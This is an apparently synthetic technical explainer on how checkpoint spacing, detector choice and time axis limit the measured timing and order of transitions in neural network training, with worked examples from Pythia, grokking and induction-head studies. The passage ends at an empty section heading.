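# How checkpoint spacing and the choice of time axis limit measured agreement on when neural network training transitions occur

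## Training stages, detectors and checkpoints

Neural networks improve fairly smoothly on average, but particular abilities and internal structures often appear within a short stretch of training. Researchers call these changes transitions and usually date them afterwards by finding where some measurement shifts across saved copies of the model. Different measurements often give dates that are close together or in a suggestive order, and a good deal of theory about how networks learn relies on these patterns. How reliable the dates are depends partly on how far apart the saved copies are and how researchers count training time.

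### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets the parameters in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a score of how badly the model predicts them) and adjusts the parameters to lower it. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

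Batch size determines how much text one training step covers. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of open language models trained with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, so one step covers 2,097,152 tokens and the whole run of about 300 billion tokens takes 143,000 steps. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists a set of GPT-2 models that saw only about half a million tokens per step.

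The learning rate scales how far each step moves the parameters. It usually follows a schedule, rising from near zero during a warm-up and often falling later. Schedules vary a lot. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, warmed up their language models over 10,000 steps, while Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, warmed up much smaller models over 10 steps and then held the rate flat. A thousand steps during a long warm-up can move a model much less than a thousand steps just after it.

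A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the model's parameters at one step in training, and the checkpoint schedule is the list of steps at which researchers save or analyse checkpoints. Checkpoints of large models take up a lot of storage, so researchers don't save one at most steps. The Pythia models, for example, have one every 1,000 steps after a denser early stretch. Training logs record the loss and any other quantities the team chose to log. Researchers who devise a new measurement later can apply it only to the saved checkpoints, unless they train the model again.

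### Two examples of a transition

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internal structure. It deliberately leaves open whether the two change at the same time and whether either changes suddenly. Other papers define the term more narrowly, but the broad sense is useful here because the dispute is about whether the changes happen at the same time.

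The best-known example in language models is the formation of induction heads. Attention heads let a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head raises the odds of "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" comes up. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training and found that these heads form early, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

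In the same window, the models became much better at using a long context. The researchers measured this as the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th. This difference rose from below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) before the window to about 0.4 after it, and stayed there. The training loss also has a small bump in the window. Models with a single layer, which cannot build the two-part circuit that an induction head needs, have neither the bump nor the jump in the loss difference.

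Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after a model has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues saw it in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, from half of the entries. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach that level and improved very little before step 100,000.

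In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model on addition modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it learned, which represents numbers as rotations around a circle at five frequencies. They then traced when that algorithm formed during training. The model memorised its training data by about step 1,400. From then until about step 9,400, the rotation algorithm grew while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) removed the memorised answers.

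### Three kinds of detector

A detector is a rule that finds and dates one or more transitions in a signal measured over training. Each date is a boundary, the time when one stage ends and the next begins. When two detectors give different boundaries, the earlier one leads and the later one lags by the difference between them. Detectors in the literature are threshold-based, slope-based or segmentation-based.

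A threshold detector dates a transition by the first time a signal crosses a fixed value. For example, Power and colleagues recorded the step at which accuracy on held-out examples first reached 99%. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, requires test accuracy of at least 98% at three consecutive evaluations, because accuracy can cross the threshold repeatedly at high learning rates. In the experiments of *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), networks sometimes fell back below 95% long after grokking. A rule based only on whether current accuracy was above 95%, rather than on when it first crossed that value, would have classified those late checkpoints as before the transition.

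A slope-based detector looks at the shape of the curve and dates the transition by its steepest point, sharpest bend or flattest point. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the bend. If f(t) is the signal at step t and Δ is some chosen distance, the boundary is the t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the rise just after t minus the rise just before it. The answer depends on Δ, and where no checkpoint exists at the required distance the researchers fill in a value from those that do.

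In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints and place stage boundaries where the LLC curve levels off. The LLC measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current parameters, meaning how freely the parameters can vary without changing the loss. Formally, the volume of nearby parameters whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, up to a logarithmic factor, and λ is the LLC. A lower LLC means a more degenerate landscape, which can also be read as a simpler model.

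Segmentation methods split the whole series into pieces and treat the points where the pieces meet as boundaries. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) fits a chain of straight lines to a score for induction heads and dates their emergence by the first knot, the point where one line meets the next. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unseen states based on 14 summary statistics of the weights, and defines a transition as a change of state.

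General-purpose changepoint algorithms, which look for points where the statistical behaviour of a series changes, are also used as detectors. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies two such algorithms to irregularly spaced checkpoints. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies another, PELT, to 19 checkpoints of a Pythia model and finds a change at step 256. Each segment into which PELT divides the series must contain at least three checkpoints, which span steps 0 to 2 at the start of the series and steps 32,000 to 143,000 at the end.

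Different kinds of detectors can give different transition times for the same curve, even with no noise and a checkpoint at every step. Suppose test accuracy climbs along the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 1500)/100)), which reaches one half at step 1,500. Four reasonable rules then give the following times for the climb.

| Rule | Kind | Boundary (step) |
|---|---|---|
| First knot of the best-fitting line that runs flat at 0, slopes up, then runs flat at 1 | Segmentation | 1,240 |
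| Sharpest upward bend (with a small Δ) | Slope-based | 1,368 |
| Steepest point | Slope-based | 1,500 |
| First crossing of 99% | Threshold | 1,960 |

The dates for this single transition span 720 steps. Applying the knot rule to an internal measure and the 99% rule to accuracy would therefore make the internal measure appear to lead by 720 steps, even if the two curves were identical.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

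Researchers compare detectors because the relative timing of changes seems to be evidence about their causes. If a loss curve, an internal measure and a behavioural test all change together, researchers naturally infer that one underlying event drives all three. If one changes first, it looks like a precursor, perhaps a cause, and possibly a useful warning sign during training.

Olsson and colleagues reason in the first way. The bump in the loss, the formation of induction heads and the gain in long-context prediction all fall in one window, and they treat them as a single "phase change". They acknowledge that this co-occurrence is only correlational evidence. They checked that no scheduled change in the learning rate fell in the window, but most of their models had read the same tokens in the same order, which could by itself make the transitions occur at the same point in training. Their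 stronger evidence comes from an architectural change that made induction heads easier to form. With this change, long-context prediction also improved earlier, and it improved even in one-layer models.

Hoogland and colleagues make a similar argument for the LLC. In their small language model, induction heads form and long-context prediction improves during the stage they identify from the LLC curve, between steps 8,500 and 17,000. This evidence is suggestive, and the researchers call it preliminary, but another change could fairly easily fall within a stage 8,500 steps long by coincidence.

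Researchers have also used the order of transitions to argue that one causes another. Chen and colleagues studied masked language models, which fill in hidden words, and found a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Attention heads that track grammatical relations appear abruptly at the start of the fall, and the models' scores on a grammar test begin to rise afterwards. The researchers inferred that this internal structure makes the grammatical ability possible, and tested this by penalising the structure during training. Under the penalty, the ability failed to develop. The penalty also hurt the models' general performance, so the result isn't conclusive, but it supports the causal claim far better than the order of the two changes could.

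Xu's early-warning signal for grokking measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order, a sign of curvature in the loss landscape. On one of the tasks, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the signal came before grokking in all 11 of those where it had a detectable onset. The size of that lead depends partly on how the two events are defined. The signal's onset is the moment it exceeds ten times its starting level (and a fixed floor), which tends to be near the beginning of its rise, while grokking is dated at 98% accuracy, near the end of the rise in accuracy. The lead time of the detector in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also depends on its alarm threshold, so the paper reports it together with the rate of false alarms. Xu also found that suppressing the relevant part of the updates during training delayed or prevented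 grokking, and this evidence doesn't depend on how either event is dated.

Some lags come from the measurement alone. Aoyama and colleagues plotted four measures of induction behaviour, and all four changed at about the same time, with copying accuracy slightly behind the others. Accuracy rises only when the right token becomes the model's top choice, so a model can learn enough to move that token from 50,257th place to second without any change in accuracy.

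Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for warning signs is retrospective. Researchers study the finished model, work out what to measure, and then measure it in checkpoints saved earlier in training. Most published lead times for warning signs therefore rest entirely on saved checkpoints. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is an exception. It forecasts when individual runs will acquire a capability, under a blind, pre-registered test. It also reports that one of its candidate indicators, based on spectral measurements, failed at the confirmation stage.

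### When the model was saved, and how time is counted

Suppose an internal measure changes at step 1,300 and a behavioural test changes at step 1,700, but the researcher has a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. Both changes are absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000. Threshold detectors will return 2,000 for both, so the researcher will record the changes as simultaneous even though they were 400 steps apart. The bracketing interval runs from the last checkpoint before a change is seen to the first at which it is seen, here from step 1,000 to step 2,000. The researcher would record the same result if the behavioural test had changed first within this interval, or if both had changed on the same step.

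More checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would reveal the order, but further analysis of the existing ones cannot recover it from those two readings.

The choice of time axis also affects the measured gap between two dates, even with a checkpoint at every step. If the two dates are known to be exactly steps 1,300 and 1,700, the gap is about 840 million tokens at Pythia's batch size, but 200 million at half a million tokens per step. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the gap is a factor of 1.31, as wide as the gap between steps 130,000 and 170,000. Weighting each step by its learning rate shrinks the gap if the model was still warming up.

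Changing between these time axes cannot reverse the order of two dates that are already fixed, because all of them increase throughout training (as long as the learning rate stays above zero). It can make the same lag look large or negligible. It can also change which point in training a slope-based detector marks as the boundary, because stretching the axis changes the shape of the curve.

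## What linear, logarithmic and mixed checkpoint schedules can resolve

A gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints doubles the training time at step 1,000 but adds only 1% at step 100,000. The same schedule can therefore be fine enough late in training and far too coarse early on. Researchers measure some lags in steps and others as ratios, so resolution has to be measured both ways.

### Gaps and ratios

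Write the checkpoints as steps t₀ < t₁ < t₂ and so on. The absolute resolution at checkpoint tₙ is the gap to the next one, and the relative resolution is the ratio of the two:

gap = tₙ₊₁ − tₙ  ratio = tₙ₊₁ / tₙ

A smaller gap between consecutive checkpoints, or a ratio closer to 1, gives finer resolution. If two changes are further apart than the gap containing the first, at least one checkpoint must fall between them, but closer changes may both fall in the same gap.

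Linear spacing places a checkpoint every g steps, so tₙ = ng and the ratio between consecutive checkpoint steps, tₙ₊₁/tₙ, is 1 + 1/n. This ratio falls from 2 at the first checkpoint after the start to 1.1 at the tenth and 1.01 at the hundredth. Logarithmic spacing places each checkpoint at r times the step of the previous one, so the gap to the next checkpoint is (r − 1)tₙ, which grows in proportion to the step.

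Logarithmic spacing needs few checkpoints. A run of 143,000 steps has 143 checkpoints at 1,000-step intervals but only 18 at doublings from step 1. Keeping the number low matters most for large models, which is partly why Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of their small models and only 15 of their large ones. A finer ratio needs more checkpoints, and it can't be kept early in training because steps are whole numbers. At a ratio of 1.01, the gap between checkpoints would be less than one step before step 100, so the schedule has to save every step up to that point and then about 730 more checkpoints to reach step 143,000.

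Checkpoints spaced by doubling leave long gaps late in training, such as those between steps 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768. The drop in test loss that Nanda and colleagues dated to steps 9,400 to 14,000 would fit in the first of these gaps, and the steep fall in loss that Chen and colleagues found between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps would fit in the second. A researcher with only those checkpoints would see that the loss had fallen, but not how it fell.

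### Pythia's 154 checkpoints

Pythia's checkpoint schedule is logarithmic at first and linear afterwards. It has one checkpoint at step 0, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

| Checkpoint (step) | Next checkpoint | Gap (steps) | Gap (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,000 | 488 | 1.0 billion | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.00 |
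| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 1.10 |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 1.01 |

Relative resolution stays near a factor of two until step 2,000, then improves steadily to 1%. A lot happens just before it improves. At Pythia's batch size, the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form (2.5 to 5 billion tokens) runs from about step 1,190 to step 2,380, and the only checkpoint inside it is step 2,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia models begin to give non-random answers to benchmark questions around step 1,000, and cites earlier work in which several kinds of specialised attention head appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000.

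*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* follows five Pythia models, saved on this schedule, through the formation of induction heads. At 1.07 billion tokens (step 512), the induction score was 0.019 and the models gained almost nothing from seeing a sequence repeated. Heads that attend to the previous token, which the induction circuit needs, already scored 0.37, about ten times their baseline. At the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93 and the gain from repetition was 9.7 nats. The previous-token heads rose first, since their score was already well above baseline at step 512, but their lead could have been a few steps or several hundred. The induction score and the gain from repetition both jumped between the same two checkpoints, so their order is unknown.

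*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final internal state into a score for every token. It reports that in three sizes of Pythia, the readout reorganises most between step 512 and about step 1,600. Only one released checkpoint, step 1,000, lies strictly inside that window, and step 1,600 falls between two checkpoints. The finding that the readout reorganises early is solid, but the width of the window mostly reflects the checkpoint schedule.

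Without the early doublings, changes early in training would be much harder to resolve. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) used 142 Pythia checkpoints spaced evenly at 1,000 steps. One set of weights in the models' feed-forward layers changed from a bell-shaped distribution to a heavier-tailed one within the first few thousand steps, so only a handful of checkpoints cover the change. The attention weights made a comparable shift at about step 20,000, with about twenty checkpoints leading up to it.

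The timing resolution of a result is limited by the checkpoints the researchers analysed, which are often sparser than those the developers released. For their benchmark scores, van der Wal and colleagues used the early checkpoints at doubling steps, then steps 1,000 and 3,000, then every tenth checkpoint from step 13,000. The step number therefore increases by a factor of 3 between steps 1,000 and 3,000, and by a factor of 4.3 between steps 3,000 and 13,000. They place the end of one learning phase and the start of another around step 10,000, but their benchmark curves have no points between steps 3,000 and 13,000.

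*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which models acquire skills, sampling about 20 checkpoints from each model, roughly one per 20 billion tokens. It uses Pythia and several other model families because their checkpoints are relatively dense, but 20 billion tokens is still about 9,500 Pythia steps. If the first sampled checkpoint came at the end of that interval, any two skills that a Pythia model acquired before it would get the same date.

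### A gap that grows with the step

Pythia's ratio changes because its developers switched from one kind of spacing to another. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) wanted smoother changes between checkpoints in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, so they let the gap grow linearly with the step number. They trained five GPT-2-sized models for 1 million steps each, and the gap grew from 100 steps to 25,000.

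Call the starting gap s₀, the final gap s₁ and the length of the run T. The intended gap at step t is

s(t) = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀)t / T.

If there is one checkpoint every s(t) steps, checkpoints accumulate at a rate of 1/s(t) per step. Adding up that rate from step 0 gives the number of checkpoints by step t:

n = ∫₀ᵗ du / s(u) = [T / (s₁ − s₀)] · ln(1 + (s₁ − s₀)t / (s₀T)).

Solving for t gives the step of the nth checkpoint:

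tₙ = [s₀T / (s₁ − s₀)] · (e^(n(s₁ − s₀)/T) − 1).

With Chang and colleagues' numbers, this becomes tₙ ≈ 4,016 × (e^(0.0249n) − 1). Rounded to whole steps, the checkpoints fall at 101, 205 and so on, up to the 221st at 981,536. The 222nd would fall after the end of the run, so there are 222 checkpoints including step 0.

Rearranging the formula shows that the checkpoints are equally spaced in ln(t + 4,016). Well before step 4,016, the constant dominates and the spacing is nearly linear, at a little over 100 steps. Well after it, the constant has little effect and the spacing is nearly logarithmic, with a ratio of about 1.025 between successive checkpoints. The gap is about 126 steps at step 1,000 (a ratio of 1.13), about 350 at step 10,000 (1.04) and about 2,600 at step 100,000 (1.03). The spacing changes gradually, unlike in Pythia's schedule, which switches suddenly at step 1,000.

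This resolution was enough to separate a sequence of early stages. The models' predictions came closest to simple word-frequency statistics around step 1,000, then to statistics over two-token sequences, then three, four and five.

These runs still have no checkpoints between the start and about step 100. By then, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. The models had already learned which tokens are common, and the checkpoints don't show how. But each step covers only 32,768 tokens, so the gap is about 3.3 million tokens long. Pythia trains on more than that, about 4.2 million tokens, in its first two steps.

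### Linear and logarithmic checkpoints together

Another way to get fine resolution at both ends of training is to combine a linear and a logarithmic schedule. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for runs of 150,000 steps. The linear schedule has a checkpoint every 100 steps. The logarithmic schedule has 1,000 values of the form 150,000^(j/999), for j from 0 to 999, each rounded down to a whole step. Without duplicates, the combined schedule has 2,203 checkpoints, about 1,500 of them from the linear schedule.

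In the logarithmic part, each checkpoint's step number is about 1.012 times the previous one's. These checkpoints are less than 100 steps apart until roughly step 8,300, so they provide the finer resolution up to that point. After that, the linear checkpoints do, because they stay 100 steps apart while the gap between logarithmic ones grows to almost 1,800 steps by the end of the run.

Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers to continue a series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule. Each model saw rules from a fixed set, whose size varied between models. A model can use ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, or it can memorise the rules in its set. With sets of 16 to 128 rules, models first approached the general method and later turned towards memorisation.

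The researchers followed this turn with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which points vary most. They ran the same 512 inputs through every checkpoint and treated each checkpoint's predictions as one point, so each training run became a path. The first component mostly followed the falling loss. The second separated the general method from memorisation, and its turning points matched the steps at which the models did best on rules from outside their set. Carroll and colleagues warn that PCA also produces smooth curves with turning points from a random walk, so much of the evidence that these turning points reflect a real change comes from that match.

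The researchers then repeated the analysis with each part of the schedule alone. The logarithmic checkpoints gave paths much like those from the full set, but the linear checkpoints gave noticeably different ones. They suggested that other kinds of variation dominate when checkpoints are evenly spaced.

This is less mysterious than it sounds. PCA ignores dates and gives every checkpoint equal weight, so a period with more checkpoints has more influence on the result. By the formulas above, about 68% of the logarithmic checkpoints come before step 10,000, but only 7% of the linear ones do. In the merged schedule the share is about a quarter, and this was evidently enough for the early changes to shape the components. (Detectors that divide a run by checkpoint number are open to the same influence.)

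Carroll and colleagues smoothed the curves from the merged and logarithmic schedules using a Gaussian kernel, a weighted moving average, with a standard deviation of 20. They reduced this to 3 for the linear schedule because its curves varied so much over the early checkpoints. If the standard deviation is counted in checkpoints, 20 would equal 2,000 steps on the linear schedule, enough to flatten most early changes. The compared curves therefore differ in smoothing as well as schedule. Different smoothing is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because smoothing the finished curves can't change which directions PCA selected.

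Models trained on two rules did best on outside rules at about step 20, and those trained on four rules did best at about step 40. The linear part of the schedule alone would have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 100, so it could not tell these dates apart.

### Transitions before the first checkpoint

Most public model families leave a much larger gap between checkpoints at the start of training. If a change is already present at the first checkpoint after step 0, its bracketing interval extends back to step 0. The time of the change then has an upper bound but no informative lower bound, and the interval is infinitely wide on a logarithmic axis because the logarithm goes to minus infinity at zero.

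*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly Pythia and Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia the preference starts to develop by about 100 million tokens, around step 48. Olmo 3's first checkpoint after step 0 is at step 1,000, by which time it has been trained on about 4.2 billion tokens. With these checkpoints, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues could confirm that both models level off later, but not that learning begins at a similar point in both.

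Families differ enormously in where their checkpoints begin:

| Model family | First checkpoint after step 0 | Spacing early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | 2.1 million tokens | Doubling up to 1.07 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 1B, early-training re-run | 2.1 billion tokens | 2.1 billion tokens |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2 billion tokens | About 4 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 1B, original run | 21 billion tokens | 21 billion tokens |
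| Apertus 8B | 210 billion tokens | About 210 billion tokens |

The Apertus figures and the Olmo 3 spacing come from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which samples both families as densely as possible near the start. OLMoE, an Ai2 model that uses only part of its parameters for each token, also has no released checkpoint until billions of tokens into training. A comparison of public families by He and colleagues lists TinyLlama's first checkpoint at step 5,000, or about 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints at intervals of 40,000 steps. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has an earlier first checkpoint, before step 1,000.

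Among recent releases, PolyPythias is the best resource for early transitions. It adds 45 training runs to the original suite, with nine new random seeds at each of five model sizes, and every run has the full set of 154 checkpoints. The largest model has 410 million parameters because the team used its compute for more seeds and checkpoints instead of larger models.

Ai2 retrained the beginning of an existing model, starting from the original's step 0. *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, a tenth of the original run's spacing. It still has none between step 0 and step 1,000, which covers the first 2.1 billion tokens. The re-run isn't an exact copy of the original, because large training runs are not fully deterministic. Ai2 suggests comparing the two at the steps they share, which are 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The date of a transition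 in the re-run is therefore good evidence of its date in the original, but the two may differ.

Late first checkpoints can also weaken a negative result. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) looks for phases in which models first expand and then compress the information they represent. The smaller SmolLM2 models showed little compression, which the paper says may be partly because their checkpoints start later than OLMo 2's.

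Comparisons between model families are especially sensitive to checkpoint spacing. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for the point at which models learn to match verbs to their subjects. They put it between 128 million and 4 billion tokens in Pythia-1B, saw a first milestone at 2 billion in OLMo-1B, and saw a jump at 6 billion in BLOOM-1B. The checkpoint they selected before BLOOM's jump was at 550 million tokens, so those two checkpoints alone show only that the jump happened somewhere between 550 million and 6 billion, an elevenfold range. That is too wide to conclude that BLOOM takes three times as many tokens as OLMo to learn subject-verb agreement.

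Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) excluded BLOOM from *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* because they judged that its available checkpoints probably come after the transition they wanted to date. They instead trained their own GPT-2 models, saving ten checkpoints at token counts that doubled from 500,000 to 256 million, then one every 500 million tokens up to 10 billion.

They asked whether models predict human reading times best at the moment when specialised attention heads form. The two dates rose together across models whose transitions were orders of magnitude apart. An error of a factor of two in either date hardly affects a trend of that size, but it matters a great deal when comparing the two dates within a single model. Some of the small models had their transition around 64 million tokens, where the neighbouring checkpoints are at 32 and 128 million, so one event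 could come several million tokens before the other and the two could still appear simultaneous.

### When a bracketing interval fails

All of this assumes that a signal crosses its threshold once and stays across. Suppose a test score is below the threshold at steps 1,000 and 2,000 and above it at step 3,000, which gives a bracketing interval of 2,000 to 3,000. If the score can fall as well as rise, it might have crossed at step 1,200, dropped back at step 1,600 and crossed again at step 2,500, so the first crossing would lie outside the interval. The first crossing must still have happened by step 3,000, but it could have happened before step 2,000, because two readings below the threshold don't show that the score stayed below it in between.

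Signals like this are common. In the PolyPythias runs, benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that the smallest Pythia model it examined partly lost its induction heads, whose score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A threshold of 0.5 would give that model one date for gaining the heads and another for losing them.

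The same paper originally dated events by when a signal reached half its maximum over the run. In one run, a single late outlier set a new maximum, which raised the threshold and changed the date of a much earlier event, so the paper switched to fixed thresholds.

Predictions for individual tokens are even less steady than average scores. Chang and colleagues measured their models' surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a token a lower probability, on a million tokens in context. They selected 269 tokens that the models eventually predicted very well despite large setbacks during training. For 92% of these, surprisal rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later fell again.

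One rule dates the learning of a token by the first time a smoothed curve gets halfway from chance to its best value, but it can count a brief early dip as learning. Among 122 rare continuations with very early dates, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%, so the models had hardly learned them.

Measurement noise can push a reading above the threshold before the real transition, and extra checkpoints can make this more likely. Suppose each reading before the transition has a 1% chance of a false crossing, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false crossing is about 10% with 10 such readings and about 63% with 100. A rule that takes the first crossing will therefore tend to give earlier dates on denser schedules, even when the model is the same.

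Measuring each checkpoint on more test examples reduces this kind of noise, but not real rises and falls between checkpoints. Xu's requirement of three consecutive readings above the threshold guards against both to some extent, but the readings must cover a stretch of training whose length depends on the schedule. Late in Pythia's training, three consecutive checkpoints span 2,000 steps, a small fraction of the run so far. Three checkpoints starting at step 512 end at step 2,000, nearly four times as far into training.

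## How coarse checkpoints hide the order of transitions

If a signal crosses its threshold once and stays across, the crossing lies in the interval between the two checkpoints that bracket it. The lag between two such crossings is therefore uncertain by the combined width of their intervals. This uncertainty is enough to hide the order of many transitions, though some reported transitions are far enough apart that their order is still clear.

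### Limits on a lag

Suppose change A first shows at checkpoint tᵢ and change B first shows at checkpoint tⱼ. The true time of A, written a, is later than the previous checkpoint, tᵢ₋₁, and no later than tᵢ. The true time of B, written b, lies between tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ in the same way. The lag b − a is smallest if A came as late as it could and B as early as it could, and largest in the opposite case, so

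tⱼ₋₁ − tᵢ < b − a < tⱼ − tᵢ₋₁.

A negative lag means that B came first. Ratios have limits of the same form, with division in place of subtraction:

tⱼ₋₁ / tᵢ < b / a < tⱼ / tᵢ₋₁.

For two simple schedules, the limits are as follows.

| B first shows | True lag, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps | True ratio b/a, with checkpoints at doublings |
|---|---|---|
| At the same checkpoint as A | −1,000 to 1,000 steps | 0.5 to 2 |
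| One checkpoint after A | 0 to 2,000 steps | 1 to 4 |
| Two checkpoints after A | 1,000 to 3,000 steps | 2 to 8 |
| Five checkpoints after A | 4,000 to 6,000 steps | 16 to 64 |

If transitions A and B are first detected at the same checkpoint, either could have happened first. If A is detected one checkpoint before B, A happened first, but the lag could be as short as one step. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for example, A could have changed at step 2,000 and B at step 2,001, and the recorded lead would be 1,000 steps. Only a lead of two or more checkpoints guarantees a lag of more than one step. On the doubling schedule, the upper limit on the ratio of B's transition step to A's is always four times the lower limit, however long the lead.

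The shorter a real lag is relative to the checkpoint spacing, the more often it disappears. If B follows A by 400 steps and the pair falls at a random position relative to checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, both changes fall between the same two checkpoints 60% of the time, and the recorded lag is zero. The other 40% of the time, the recorded lag is 1,000 steps. No single run shows the true lag, but the average over many runs with varied timing would be close to 400 steps.

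All these limits apply to signals that describe the model at a single checkpoint. They are wider for a signal that combines several checkpoints.

### When the recorded order can reverse

Coarse checkpoints cannot reverse the order of two changes if each signal crosses its threshold only once and both are measured at the same checkpoints. Each change is recorded at the first checkpoint at or after it. If A changes before B, any checkpoint at or after B's change also comes after A's, so A is never recorded later than B. Coarse spacing can still shrink A's lead to a tie or lengthen it by almost one checkpoint interval.

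Recording two transitions on different schedules can reverse their apparent order. Suppose an internal measure changes at step 1,100, but the researcher can compute it only at checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart. The loss drops at step 1,400, and the training program logs it at every step. The change in the internal measure first appears at the step 2,000 checkpoint, so it is recorded 600 steps after the loss drop even though it happened 300 steps before it.

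The general limits still hold. Because the date of B is exact, they place the lag between 1,400 − 2,000 = −600 steps and 1,400 − 1,000 = 400 steps, so they correctly leave the order open. Reading the loss only at the checkpoints would turn the false reversal into a tie, because both changes would show at step 2,000, but it would discard the exact date of B. If the loss had dropped at step 950, that date would show that B came more than 50 steps before A.

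Pythia's training loss logs and checkpoints are both public, so researchers could easily mix data from the two. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) takes its own measurements of Pythia models at 1,000-step intervals and uses the loss logs only as context.

Even when two signals are measured at the same checkpoints, their order can appear reversed if one crosses its threshold and falls back between checkpoints. If signal A is past its threshold from step 1,100 to step 1,800 and again from step 3,500 onward, checkpoints every 1,000 steps first detect the crossing at step 4,000. If signal B crosses once, at step 1,900, and stays past its threshold, they detect it at step 2,000, so B appears to cross first even though A did.

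### Coincidence by chance

Ties also arise between unrelated changes. If a run is divided into ten intervals and a boundary is equally likely to fall in any of them, two independent boundaries have a 10% chance of falling in the same interval. Counting neighbouring intervals as agreement raises the chance to 28%, because 10 of the 100 possible ordered pairs of intervals are identical and 18 are neighbours. With N equally likely intervals, the two chances are 1/N and (3N − 2)/N².

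Detectors that return several boundaries each will coincide somewhere more often. If two detectors each pick three of the ten intervals at random, the chance that they share at least one is

1 − (7 × 6 × 5) / (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 71%.

When some intervals are more likely than others, the chance of a tie between two single boundaries is the sum of the squared interval probabilities, p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N². This sum is always larger than it would be if all N intervals were equally likely. Its reciprocal is the number of equally likely intervals that would produce ties just as often, which is a fair measure of how much the schedule can distinguish.

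This number can be far below the count of checkpoints. A schedule with one checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000 has 142 intervals. If boundaries were equally likely at any step, two independent ones would tie 0.7% of the time. But many known transitions come early, so it may be more realistic to spread the boundaries evenly in log time. The interval from step 1,000n to step 1,000(n + 1) then has probability

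pₙ = ln((n + 1)/n) / ln 143,

and the squares add up to 0.039. Two independent boundaries would therefore tie 3.9% of the time, as they would with about 25 equal intervals. They would fall in the same or neighbouring intervals 9.4% of the time. The first interval alone, from step 1,000 to step 2,000, covers 14% of the log range and produces half of all the chance ties.

A tie is weak evidence of a common cause if it was likely to happen by chance. If a tie had a 10% chance of happening anyway, it favours a common cause over chance by a factor of at most ten, and reaches ten only if a common cause would make the tie certain.

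### The snapshots behind the induction-head result

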